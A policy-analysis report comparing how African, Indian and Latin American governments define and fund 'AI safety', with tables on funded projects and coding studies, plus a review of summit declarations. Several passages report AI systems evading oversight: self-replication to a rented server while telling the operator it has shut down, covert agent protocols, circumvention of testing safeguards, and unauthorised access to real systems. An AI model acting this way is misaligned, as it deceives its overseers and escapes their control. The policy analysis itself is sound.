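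In regional and national texts, "safe" often means even less. Ministers in Cartagena used "segura" only in lists of adjectives. The African Union strategy defines safe systems mostly as ones that intruders can't enter. South Africa's 2024 framework is similar. Segun and colleagues report that the framework's provisional section on safety and security calls for "robust cybersecurity protocols" and for ways to identify and reduce AI risks in general. Morocco's National Human Rights Council approached AI safety through "Human Rights by Design", which may have added to the country's reputation for caution.

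Kenya is a partial exception. Its Digital Masterplan, which predates its AI strategy, calls for assurance before wide deployment that AI systems will operate in a "controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner". The wording could cover the ability to stop a system, but it could also describe any well-engineered machine.

By this stage, the health ministry could call its agent "safe" after checking its data storage and its performance in five languages. Each group of drafters could keep the word "safe", add the harms its members cared about, and pass a longer list to the next group, without anyone deciding that loss of control was unimportant.

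### Trusted, trustworthy and responsible

"Trustworthy" describes a system, while "trusted" describes what people think of it. The ministry could make its agent more trusted with an advertising campaign, but making it more trustworthy would take testing and repairs. The campaign would make matters worse if it led clinics to trust the agent more than it deserved, because they would check its orders less often.

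MeitY's guidelines treat trust largely as a condition for adoption. In the foreword, S. Krishnan argued that weak safety measures could hold back the use of AI. This is a good commercial reason to fix problems that users notice, but a much weaker reason to look for failures that nobody has experienced, because those don't yet reduce adoption.

Software can't answer for what it does, so the word "responsible" is useful only if someone names the person or company that must answer for it. The UN drafters instead listed responsibility as a property of AI systems. Indian officials also use "responsible" to explain "safe". According to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the ministry told MPs that the purpose of "Safe & Trusted AI" was to carry out "Responsible AI projects". Both terms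 are broad, so only the list of projects shows what they mean.

### *Seguridad* and *segurança*

In English, "safety" usually means preventing accidental harm, while "security" usually means protection against attackers. Spanish speakers normally use "seguridad" for both, and Portuguese speakers use "segurança". "Seguridad pública" means policing, so the Montevideo roadmap's study of discrimination in public security has little to do with frontier AI safety.

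The UN's translators tried to preserve the distinction. They rendered "safe, secure and trustworthy" as "seguros, protegidos y fiables", with "protegidos" (protected) standing for "secure". This works well in the title, but less well in the rest of the draft:

- "Fiables" stands for "trustworthy" in the title and for "reliable" in the definition. In Spanish, then, one of the things that makes a system "fiable" is being "fiable".
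- States should invest in "seguridad de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial". On its own, this could mean protecting AI systems from hackers or preventing them from causing accidents. A ministry could buy a firewall and reasonably believe it had done what the sentence asks.

Names of institutions cause the same problem. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal more attention to crime and national security. Segun and colleagues note that several institutes have made this change. Both names naturally translate into Spanish as "Instituto de Seguridad de la IA", so an official in Bogotá who read about the institute before and after the renaming could miss the change.

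In the Cartagena text, "segura" can mean "safe" or "secure", and the Spanish doesn't favor either reading. Translating it as "safe" makes the ministers appear closer to the debate about frontier models, while "secure" suggests they are worried about hackers. Portuguese texts, including Brazil's bill, need the same care wherever "segurança" appears without an explanation.

The ambiguity can mislead readers, but it doesn't explain why the Latin American declarations omit loss of control. Spanish and Portuguese have the words "ciberseguridad" and "cibersegurança" for protection against hackers, and a minister could easily describe in either language an AI system that people cannot stop.

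### What "Safe and Trusted AI" funds

India selected its projects in two rounds. News On AIR (2024) reported the first eight in October 2024, and Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced five more a year later. The table sorts them by main purpose, using their titles and the short descriptions the Press Information Bureau gave for the first eight.

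| Category | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Synthetic data to reduce bias; fairer medical AI; fairness certification; audits that involve citizens; gender bias in farming models | 5 |
| Privacy | Privacy-preserving training that withstands attacks; "unlearning" in generative models; explainable, privacy-preserving analysis of crowds | 3 |
| Deepfakes | A detection and governance framework; detection of fake video, audio and signatures; real-time detection of fake voices | 3 |
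| Robustness | Penetration testing of generative AI; risk testing of large language models in use | 2 |
| Control | None | 0 |

Some of these projects could also address catastrophic risks. Unlearning means making a trained model lose particular information. The project description doesn't specify which information, so the researchers could use it to remove personal data or instructions for growing a pathogen. Removing pathogen instructions would make this the programme's most relevant project on biological misuse. Penetration testing means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the team could extend it to check whether an agent evades shutdown. The descriptions don't mention pathogens or shutdown evasion.

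The crowd project is the oddest because it aims to protect the public by using AI, rather than to protect the public from AI. Its researchers want AI to analyse human activity accurately and intelligibly, for "effective security in crowded environment". Segun and colleagues list police use of facial recognition among the risks to African democracy. The Indian project differs in that it is meant to preserve privacy, but closely related technology can count as safety work in one country and a safety risk in another.

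The first call's themes were probably a more important reason for the missing category than the number of applicants. They included bias mitigation, privacy, explainability and algorithm auditing, but not control. A researcher who wanted to study shutdown resistance would have had to present it as something like "AI governance testing". A lack of applicants doesn't explain the gap, because the first round attracted more than 2,000 proposals, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects eight projects to enhance ethical AI development*, and the second more than 400.

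The programme also has little money. The five-year IndiaAI Mission allocates it ₹20.46 crore (about 205 million rupees), or 0.2% of the mission's total budget, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Computing capacity gets 44%, and overheads and contingency get five times as much as safety. Even a programme devoted entirely to control couldn't do much with this sum, though testing existing models costs far less than building a new one.

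India chose all 13 projects before publishing its guidelines in November 2025, so the selectors couldn't have followed the guidelines' passage on loss of control. The timing explains less the longer India goes without adding projects. In October 2026, Business Standard reported that Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, still put the number at 13. He planned more once the AI Safety Institute was formally constituted, which suggests that the institute was still not fully established. In calling for guardrails, he cited Mythos and attacks by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Those examples are much closer to loss of control and large-scale misuse than any project the programme funds.

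### How access comes to count as safety

Inclusion and capacity-building enter the meaning of safety through an argument that starts well:

1. An AI system trained on little data about some group will often work badly for that group, and may hurt its members.
2. People who can't use AI at all lose its benefits, so exclusion is itself a harm.
3. Data, computing power and training reduce exclusion, so providing them makes AI safer.

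The medicine agent shows why the first step is right. If it misreads requests in Oromo and sends the wrong drug, a patient may die. Poor language coverage could also weaken protection against misuse, because a model that refuses to explain a poison in English might explain it in a language its developer barely tested.

The second step changes the subject from injuries AI causes to benefits people miss. A country may reasonably care more about the missed benefits, but providing them takes different work from preventing injuries. In the draft resolution, the UN General Assembly lists wider digital divides among the risks of badly designed or misused AI. It decides in the first operative paragraph to close the AI divide, and in the second it promotes safe systems partly as a way to do so. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister added "inclusive" to the UN's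 three adjectives and argued that countries of the Global South must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance, according to IANS.

The third step fails for some dangers. Wider access helps people whom AI has excluded, but it can increase the harm from a model that criminals could use to attack hospitals. Anthropic restricted Mythos to a few trusted organisations, which was a safety measure in the frontier sense. The same decision excluded any African or Indian bank that couldn't use the model to check its own software, and arguably made it less safe. A policy that counts all access as safety offers no way to resolve this conflict.

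Capacity still matters for catastrophic risk. Segun and colleagues cite a figure that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and point out that this makes complex evaluations of frontier models difficult.

### An African agenda for AI safety

Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers and practitioners mostly at African institutions, make the best case for a broad meaning. They accept that frontier models pose universal risks and include existential harm in their definition of the field. But they worry that if powerful states concentrate on the technical side, global rules will neglect the social and economic harms to which African countries are especially vulnerable.

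Their risk profile borrows three categories from the 2025 international safety report:

- Malicious use covers surveillance, election interference, foreign influence, terrorism, cybercrime and abuse of women and girls. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions.
- Malfunction covers unreliable and biased systems. Many models learn mainly from Western data, and a power cut can stop a diagnostic tool in the middle of its work.
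- Systemic risks cover jobs and the environment. Automation threatens the call centres and outsourced office work on which Kenya and Ghana have built part of their growth, while discarded hardware adds to toxic waste.

This is far more concrete than most official strategies, and it shows that "ordinary" harms can be deadly. Segun and colleagues recall that during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, manipulation of public opinion led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. If AI made such campaigns cheaper and more convincing during a worse epidemic, deaths could reach a catastrophic scale even if no frontier model escaped control.

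However, the international report treats loss of control as a malfunction, whereas Segun and colleagues put the phrase in a heading under malicious use. The passage under that heading covers autonomous drones, armed groups hijacking military AI, unsupervised private military contractors and terrorist propaganda. People losing control of weapons to other people is a serious danger in the Sahel, but it is different from the malfunction the international report describes. Biological weapons, which the international report includes under malicious use, don't appear in the African profile. The paper cites an Anthropic study of AI models as possible "insider threats", but uses it to support a point about whether language models can become reliable enough for uses such as teaching.

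Segun and colleagues propose five measures:

1. Governments would base AI safety policy on human rights and protect the people most exposed to harm.
2. An African AI Safety Institute would test locally developed models, study risks, and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Schools, online courses and public campaigns would teach people about AI and its dangers.
4. An early-warning system would detect deepfakes and coordinated manipulation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
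5. An annual African Union forum, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, would track incidents and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the continent.

The institute would do the most to reduce catastrophic risk, because it could test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The forum could also help, because a single small country has little chance of getting safety information from a large American developer, and 55 countries together might have a better one. The early-warning system would help against mass manipulation but wouldn't detect an agent that hides its actions from its operator.

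### Whether safety should mean less

When "safety" is used broadly, a government can easily claim to work on AI safety while doing nothing about catastrophe. A minister could truthfully list the 13 Indian projects, a literacy campaign and a new data centre. A team building a deepfake detector can demonstrate it within a year, while the best result of research on control may be an accident that never happens. If both compete for one small "safety" budget, the detector will usually get the money. The African paper is a milder example. It begins with a list of dangers that includes loss of control and biological weapons, but its proposals address neither in its original sense.

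Defenders of the broad meaning can reply that a narrow one would exclude most of the harm Africans currently face from AI. A narrow meaning might also lead to less work on catastrophe, since a ministry with urgent problems may never fund an institute that studies only hypothetical ones. Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries in one index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, even under a broad definition. An institute that started with election deepfakes would at least have staff, computers and contacts when a dangerous model appeared.

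That is a good reason to keep the broad meaning, but it doesn't ensure that anyone at the institute works on severe risks. Governments could largely solve this by reporting their safety spending by subject, with separate lines for bias, privacy, misuse and control. They wouldn't have to agree on which risk matters most, and anyone could see if a subject received no money. India could start by listing control as a theme alongside bias and deepfakes in its next call for proposals.

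## Studies that measure how these texts treat severe risk

The main study of official African texts, which Iluobe and Selvan completed in July 2026, uses a "safety" score that may not show which risks a government writes about. They conclude that African governments pay some attention to near-term harms such as disinformation and very little to longer-term dangers from advanced AI. That is broadly right, but their ratings don't measure attention to catastrophic risk. No comparable study of India or Latin America seems to exist.

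### Thirty-five speeches and fourteen strategies

Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements on AI that ten African governments and the African Union issued from 2023 to 2026. They also collected AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They read every document in full and coded it by hand because they judged the speeches too few and too varied for automated methods.

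The researchers rated each strategy on tone, emphasis on development, safety, and institutional detail. They also sorted governments by how they talk about AI in public. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine the two.

| Government | Strategy: tone | Strategy: safety | Speeches: tone | Speeches: safety | Posture in speeches |
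|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Enthusiastic / instrumental | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Low | Development Champion |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Enthusiastic | Low | Development Champion |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
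| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Mixed | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Enthusiastic / instrumental | Low | Development Champion |
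| Benin | Instrumental | Low | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Morocco | Cautious | High | Cautious | High | Governance Advocate |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Not covered | Enthusiastic | Low | Development Champion |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |

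All fourteen strategies scored "high" for emphasis on development, while six scored "low" for safety. Every strategy except Mauritania's was rated "substantive" for institutional detail, so that rating does little to distinguish detailed plans from vague ones.

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" safety, which concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" safety, which concerns longer-term dangers, from the concentration of power to misaligned AI. They found that when governments discussed safety, it was overwhelmingly the proximate kind. They attribute this partly to limited resources and to the priority of catching up economically.

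### What a "high" safety rating measures

The safety rating also covers ethics and governance in general, so a "high" rating doesn't show that a strategy mentions severe risk. Iluobe and Selvan say they coded the texts for proximate safety, structural safety or minimal engagement with either, but their tables give only one combined rating. The study would have been much more useful on severe risk if they had published the structural ratings separately.

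Even a separate rating for structural safety would have missed some severe risks. Neither of the study's lists includes the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. The study's definition of structural safety includes misaligned systems, but it matches structural safety mainly to the socioeconomic and environmental part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,700 AI risks. The repository puts AI systems pursuing their own goals under system failures, and weapons under malicious use. A coder who followed that match closely could record a passage on the market power of technology companies as structural but have no obvious place for a passage on loss of control.

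They also state their finding about structural risks more strongly in the conclusion than in the results. The results report that these risks get little attention, which fits the texts. The conclusion seems to claim that they get none, which is an overstatement, because Nigeria's draft lists existential risks and the concentration of power, and the African Union strategy mentions existential risks once.

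Some ratings also seem inconsistent with the paper's discussion. Iluobe and Selvan describe Ethiopia as focused much more heavily on adoption, yet rate its strategy "medium-high" for safety, the same as Kenya's. They name South Africa among the countries with relatively greater emphasis on governance, though its strategy scores below Ethiopia's. They call Nigeria "intermediate" in the discussion, but its strategy ties for the highest rating. This is probably because the discussion mostly follows the speeches, where Ethiopia scores "low", South Africa "medium-high" and Nigeria "medium". Quoting one overall safety rating for a country could therefore be misleading.

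The speech ratings rest on less evidence: 35 items across eleven governments, or about three each. Iluobe and Selvan warn that the content of a speech depends on its occasion and audience, and that strategies tend to promise more than governments can soon deliver.

Researchers usually check hand coding by having two people rate the same texts separately and measuring how much more often they agree than chance would produce. Suppose two coders gave 10 of the 14 strategies the same safety rating, and chance alone would have produced 4 matches. Their 6 matches beyond chance, out of a possible 10, give a score of 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. Iluobe and Selvan report no such test, and they don't define the boundary between "medium" and "medium-high". The gap between Morocco and Zambia is probably real, but a half-step difference between Kenya and South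 Africa could easily disappear if someone else coded the texts.

### A keyword count in three documents

Counting keywords avoids disagreements between coders, because anyone who runs the same search gets the same number, but choosing the words is difficult. The table shows the results of searching for a short list of words in the main text of the *Declaración de Santiago* in Spanish, the English version of the *Declaration of Montevideo*, and MeitY's guidelines for India.

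| Search term | Santiago | Montevideo | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| "existential" / "existencial" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "loss of control" / "pérdida de control" | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "catastroph-" / "catastróf-" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "frontier" / "frontera" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "disinformation" / "desinformación" | 0 | 0 | 5 |

How much attention these texts appear to give severe risk depends on the search term. India's guidelines never use "existential", so a search for that word alone would suggest that India ignores severe risk as completely as the ministers in Santiago did. But the guidelines use "loss of control" five times, as often as "disinformation". The African Union strategy uses "existential" once and never uses "loss of control", so it ranks above India's guidelines on the first term and below them on the second.

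Neither count measures how seriously the drafters took the risk. Of India's five hits, one is a heading, one is a cross-reference to that heading and one is an entry in a list. The other two are in the warning about agents with covert protocols and the recommendation to require safeguards. A search that included endnotes would add a sixth hit, from the title of the RAND report, but would miss "the risk of losing control", which opens the section on the subject.

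False hits are common too. India's guidelines use "frontier" twice, once for India's "next frontier of development" and once for expertise in frontier technologies, and neither use is related to frontier AI. Searching for "control" instead would find the missed sentence, but also two passages about people's control over data. In the Santiago text it would find "controlar los riesgos", which concerns regulation. Even the full phrase "loss of control" would produce a false hit in Kenya's strategy, where it refers to foreign companies and Kenyan data.

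Document length also affects the number of mentions. India's guidelines run to about sixty pages and the Santiago declaration to four. At India's rate of one mention every twelve pages, four pages would contain about a third of a mention, so a count of zero for Santiago is weak evidence on its own. Reading the declaration, however, shows that it does not discuss loss of control.

A study's results can depend as much on which document it examines as on which words it searches for. The Montevideo Declaration scores zero on disinformation, but the roadmap that the same ministers approved sets up joint work against it. The Press Information Bureau's summary of India's guidelines omits loss of control, which the full text mentions.

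### Topic models and surveys of many countries

A topic model is a program that groups words that tend to occur together. It might put "school", "teacher" and "skills" in one topic and "privacy", "consent" and "data" in another, then estimate how much of each document belongs to each topic. The researcher names the topics afterwards. For example, a George Mason University report on national AI policies lists clusters of topics with their ten leading words and associated countries.

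Topic modelling works well for finding what governments write about most. It is badly suited to rare subjects, because three paragraphs on loss of control in a sixty-page document will usually be grouped into a larger topic such as "risk" or "regulation". The researcher can increase the number of topics, but then has to decide whether a small cluster of words means anything.

Large surveys of AI strategies mostly examine broad priorities. A report from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, used computational methods to analyse 213 documents from 54 countries. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* describes a text analysis which found that countries combine aims such as economic growth and public-sector reform in more varied ways than the American, European and Chinese models suggest. This is a reason not to assume that India or Brazil will copy one of those models,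 but it does not measure concern about catastrophe.

Existing lists of risks can also leave these regions out. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) takes its government categories only from the European Union, the United States and China. A list built that way might include biological weapons, but it would have no obvious category for the African Union's "risks to African values".

Researchers have also counted AI risks in newspapers, which are easier to compare across countries than strategies are. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries, found that existential risks made up about 3.5% of the coded items (1,647). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries including India and South Africa, found that the risks given priority differed by country. Both studies measure news coverage, and a government's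 strategy may leave out risks that the press covers.

### Classification by language model

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) gave a language model more than 950 documents, a list of risks and a scoring guide, and had it score every risk for each document. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, standards and similar texts kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The project has since grown to more than 1,000 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*.

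Most of these documents are American, and the archive is largely in English, which is a particular problem for Latin America. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its results don't represent AI governance worldwide. Its main findings are for the whole collection, so they include no usable figure for India, Africa or Latin America.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides an American baseline. It analyses 684 proposed and enacted federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model scored each document 1 for no mention of a risk, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for "good coverage", which usually meant at least a paragraph describing clear measures against the risk.

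| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 6% | 10 |

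US federal authorities rarely wrote about AI systems pursuing their own goals, even though many of the leading developers are American. Countries that import AI are therefore not the only ones whose policy documents neglect loss of control. But the comparison makes the African and Latin American texts look somewhat better than they should. Many US documents, such as a bill on AI training for procurement staff, are too narrow to have any reason to discuss runaway systems, while a national strategy that covers everything from farming to diplomacy has more reason to do so.

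The weapons category also hides the most important difference among the African and Indian texts. It combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so Kenya's strategy would count as covering the category just because it addresses cyberattacks, even though it contains nothing on biological misuse.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that its language model tended to credit documents with covering a risk when they merely used governance terms. A note to its *AI Governance Map* says the model misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that readers should not rely on the category's high ranking. Hung and colleagues' scoring guide tells the model not to count a document just for describing governance structures, but "governance failure" still ranked second in their results, with 267 documents.

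The models have had little testing on rare risks. According to CSET's summary of the project, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5. If only 6% of documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, there is about a 70% chance that six randomly chosen documents would include no example. The test could then reveal false positives, but not whether the model recognises the risk when it appears. A larger validation study was still under way in spring 2026.

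In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five AI models compare ten policy documents, and the results varied substantially between models. Three human experts who scored two pairs of those documents largely agreed with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs. Semitsu and colleagues work at Japan's AI safety institute, which would benefit from a reliable automatic method, so their caution about automated comparison is somewhat more credible.

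A model can also score texts consistently but measure the wrong thing. The instructions reproduced in *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) have a model score "safety concern" in European consultation documents from 0 to 5, according to whether a text discusses safety risks, accidents or the reliability of AI systems. A long complaint about unreliable translation software and a warning about human extinction could both score 4 under that definition, and repeated runs wouldn't separate them.

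### Scoring what a document requires

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, used a scale much closer to the four-step one. Franklin scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions or recommended practices, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64. When the risks were grouped into eight areas, 58% of the scores were 0 and 2% were 3.

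Alignment and control scored highest of the eight areas, at 1.04, which seems to contradict the American figures. The difference probably comes from the sample. Franklin chose documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI and included safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both scored 2.3 in this area. Removing those two would lower the average only to about 0.9, so the selection as a whole probably matters more than the company policies. One person also judged which 21 documents were prominent, and one person scored them, though Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning so that others could object.

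India's passage on loss of control would score 2 on Franklin's scale, which requires only recommended practices for that score. On the four-step scale it stops at "explained", because the committee assigned nobody to act on it. Kenya's cybersecurity task force reaches the top of the four-step scale because it has an assigned task, but it would score only 2 on Franklin's scale without audits, penalties or some other means of enforcement. Averages from the two scales are therefore not comparable, even though both range from silence to action.

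Indices such as the Global Index on Responsible AI score countries instead of documents. This can capture work that no strategy mentions, such as the Indian market regulator's response to Mythos. But their categories are often broad. For example, Segun and colleagues count 11 African countries as active on safety, in a category that also includes accuracy, so a project to improve crop forecasts could be enough to qualify.

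To judge whether a low count of mentions is surprising, *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the share of US state AI committee reports that mention each risk with the share of sources in the MIT repository that do. The same comparison would suit India and Latin America, where the main texts are few enough for two people who read English, Spanish and Portuguese to code them all by hand.

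## What the same governments have signed internationally

Kenya's AI strategy of March 2025 doesn't mention biological weapons or AI systems that people cannot stop. Ten months earlier, Kenya, India, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico had all joined a ministerial statement in Seoul that describes both dangers. A study that coded only domestic texts would miss this. But international texts don't always go further than domestic ones. India published guidelines with a section on loss of control, and the declaration from the summit it hosted three months later leaves the subject out.

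### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Six governments from the three regions attended the first AI safety summit in November 2023: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Brazil and Chile, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). All six agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed this risk to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also gave the reason that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which is just enough for a rating of "explained" on the four-step scale.

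The declaration's commitments were much weaker than its description of the risks. Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. A government could cite the declaration to support either a testing laboratory or a data centre.

Ministers were far more specific six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model might evade human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation". An example would be an agent that copies itself to a rented server and then tells its operator that it has shut down. The ministers also recognised that a model could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons,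 and linked this risk to the existing treaties on those weapons. None of the main regional and domestic texts mentions this weapons risk.

The Seoul ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries, including models used there but developed elsewhere. This applied to Kenya and Rwanda as much as to the United States. The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The statement reaches only the "explained" level because the words "plan" and "ambition" don't assign a task to anyone. Brazil, which had attended the Bletchley summit, did not join the statement, and neither did South Africa.

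The Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired with France, shifted the emphasis. More than 60 signatories backed AI that is "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure, [and] trustworthy", according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. A British spokesperson complained that the statement didn't sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Britain had an interest in continuing the earlier agenda, having hosted Bletchley and co-chaired Seoul, but the complaint seems fair, because the quoted wording lists qualities AI should have without setting a threshold.

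### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India organised it around seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

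The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". The closest it comes to addressing severe risk is a remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice. If someone uploaded a test for resistance to shutdown, a small country could use it for free, but nobody is required to upload one. The declaration scores "absent" on both loss of control and biological misuse.

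The original list of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Twelve of the countries are African, including Kenya, Rwanda, Morocco, Egypt, Ethiopia and Senegal. Ten are from Latin America and the Caribbean, including Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru. Nigeria, South Africa, Colombia, Argentina and Uruguay are not on the list. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian public information page, gives a later total of 91.

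The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi alongside China, Russia and Iran. India probably gave up substance to get such varied signatories, since a text that all five can accept is unlikely to commit anyone to much. But the need for consensus can't fully explain the weak text, because China and the United States had both signed a declaration at Bletchley that referred to "catastrophic" harm. A sentence at least that strong was therefore possible in principle.

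### BRICS and CELAC

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, adopted a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders came closest to addressing loss of control when they called for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". That phrase is in a paragraph about a "harmonious human-machine relationship", and they did not describe a system that might reject human authority. On misuse, they listed fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. They also promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks" but did not specify the long-term risks. The statement's guidelines apply only to non-military AI.

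The BRICS leaders asked for a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They worried that a few actors might own it, which would deepen inequality and create new kinds of technological dependence. This concern is serious but different from the risk of losing control of AGI. If every BRICS country had its own AGI, the concern about ownership would largely disappear, but the chance that at least one system escaped its operators' control might well rise.

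The *Declaración de Bogotá* (2026), adopted by CELAC, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, on 21 March, devotes one of its 35 paragraphs to AI. In it, heads of state and government recognise AI's potential to drive development and narrow the digital divide. They call for international approaches that are "compatibles, responsables, éticos y seguros" (compatible, responsible, ethical and safe or secure), and for cooperation on infrastructure, skills, connectivity and data. The declaration is scored "absent" on both loss of control and misuse at scale.

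The same leaders opened the declaration by reaffirming the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the region, so they were willing to discuss mass destruction in general. The AI paragraph also does not seem to have been weakened to settle a dispute. No government dissociated itself from it, although eleven did so from the paragraph on the embargo against Cuba and Argentina did so from one on climate finance. Nicaragua did not adopt the declaration at all.

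### The UN dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The recurring themes were AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation. El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, was one of the two co-chairs.

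Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. The United Nations' *La ONU inaugura el Diálogo Global con un llamamiento urgente* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to prioritise capacity-building, while most other groups put safety first. This preference was reported for governments in general, not just those of poorer countries, but it matches what African and Latin American ministers write at home. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the meeting that for the Global South AI is "first and foremost a development issue" (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

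Governments from these regions had already organised at the UN along these lines. Morocco and the United States host a group of friends on AI for sustainable development, and Zambia and China host one on capacity-building, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Morocco's leading role in the first group is a little surprising, since it is supposedly the most cautious government in Africa.

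### September to December 2026

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, gave the clearest warning from any leader in the three regions at a BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026. He urged his colleagues to listen to what AI developers were saying about their own products. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his list of risks, which includes "assistance in biological weapons development" and systems that "may become difficult for human beings to control". He agreed with industry leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI companies should face outside checks and audits. He also wanted BRICS to set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* (2026).

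Eight days later, Ramaphosa and Kenya's president, William Ruto, were among 22 leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories noted that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. No Indian or Latin American leader had signed at its launch, though the call stayed open to new signatories.

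At the UN General Assembly that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

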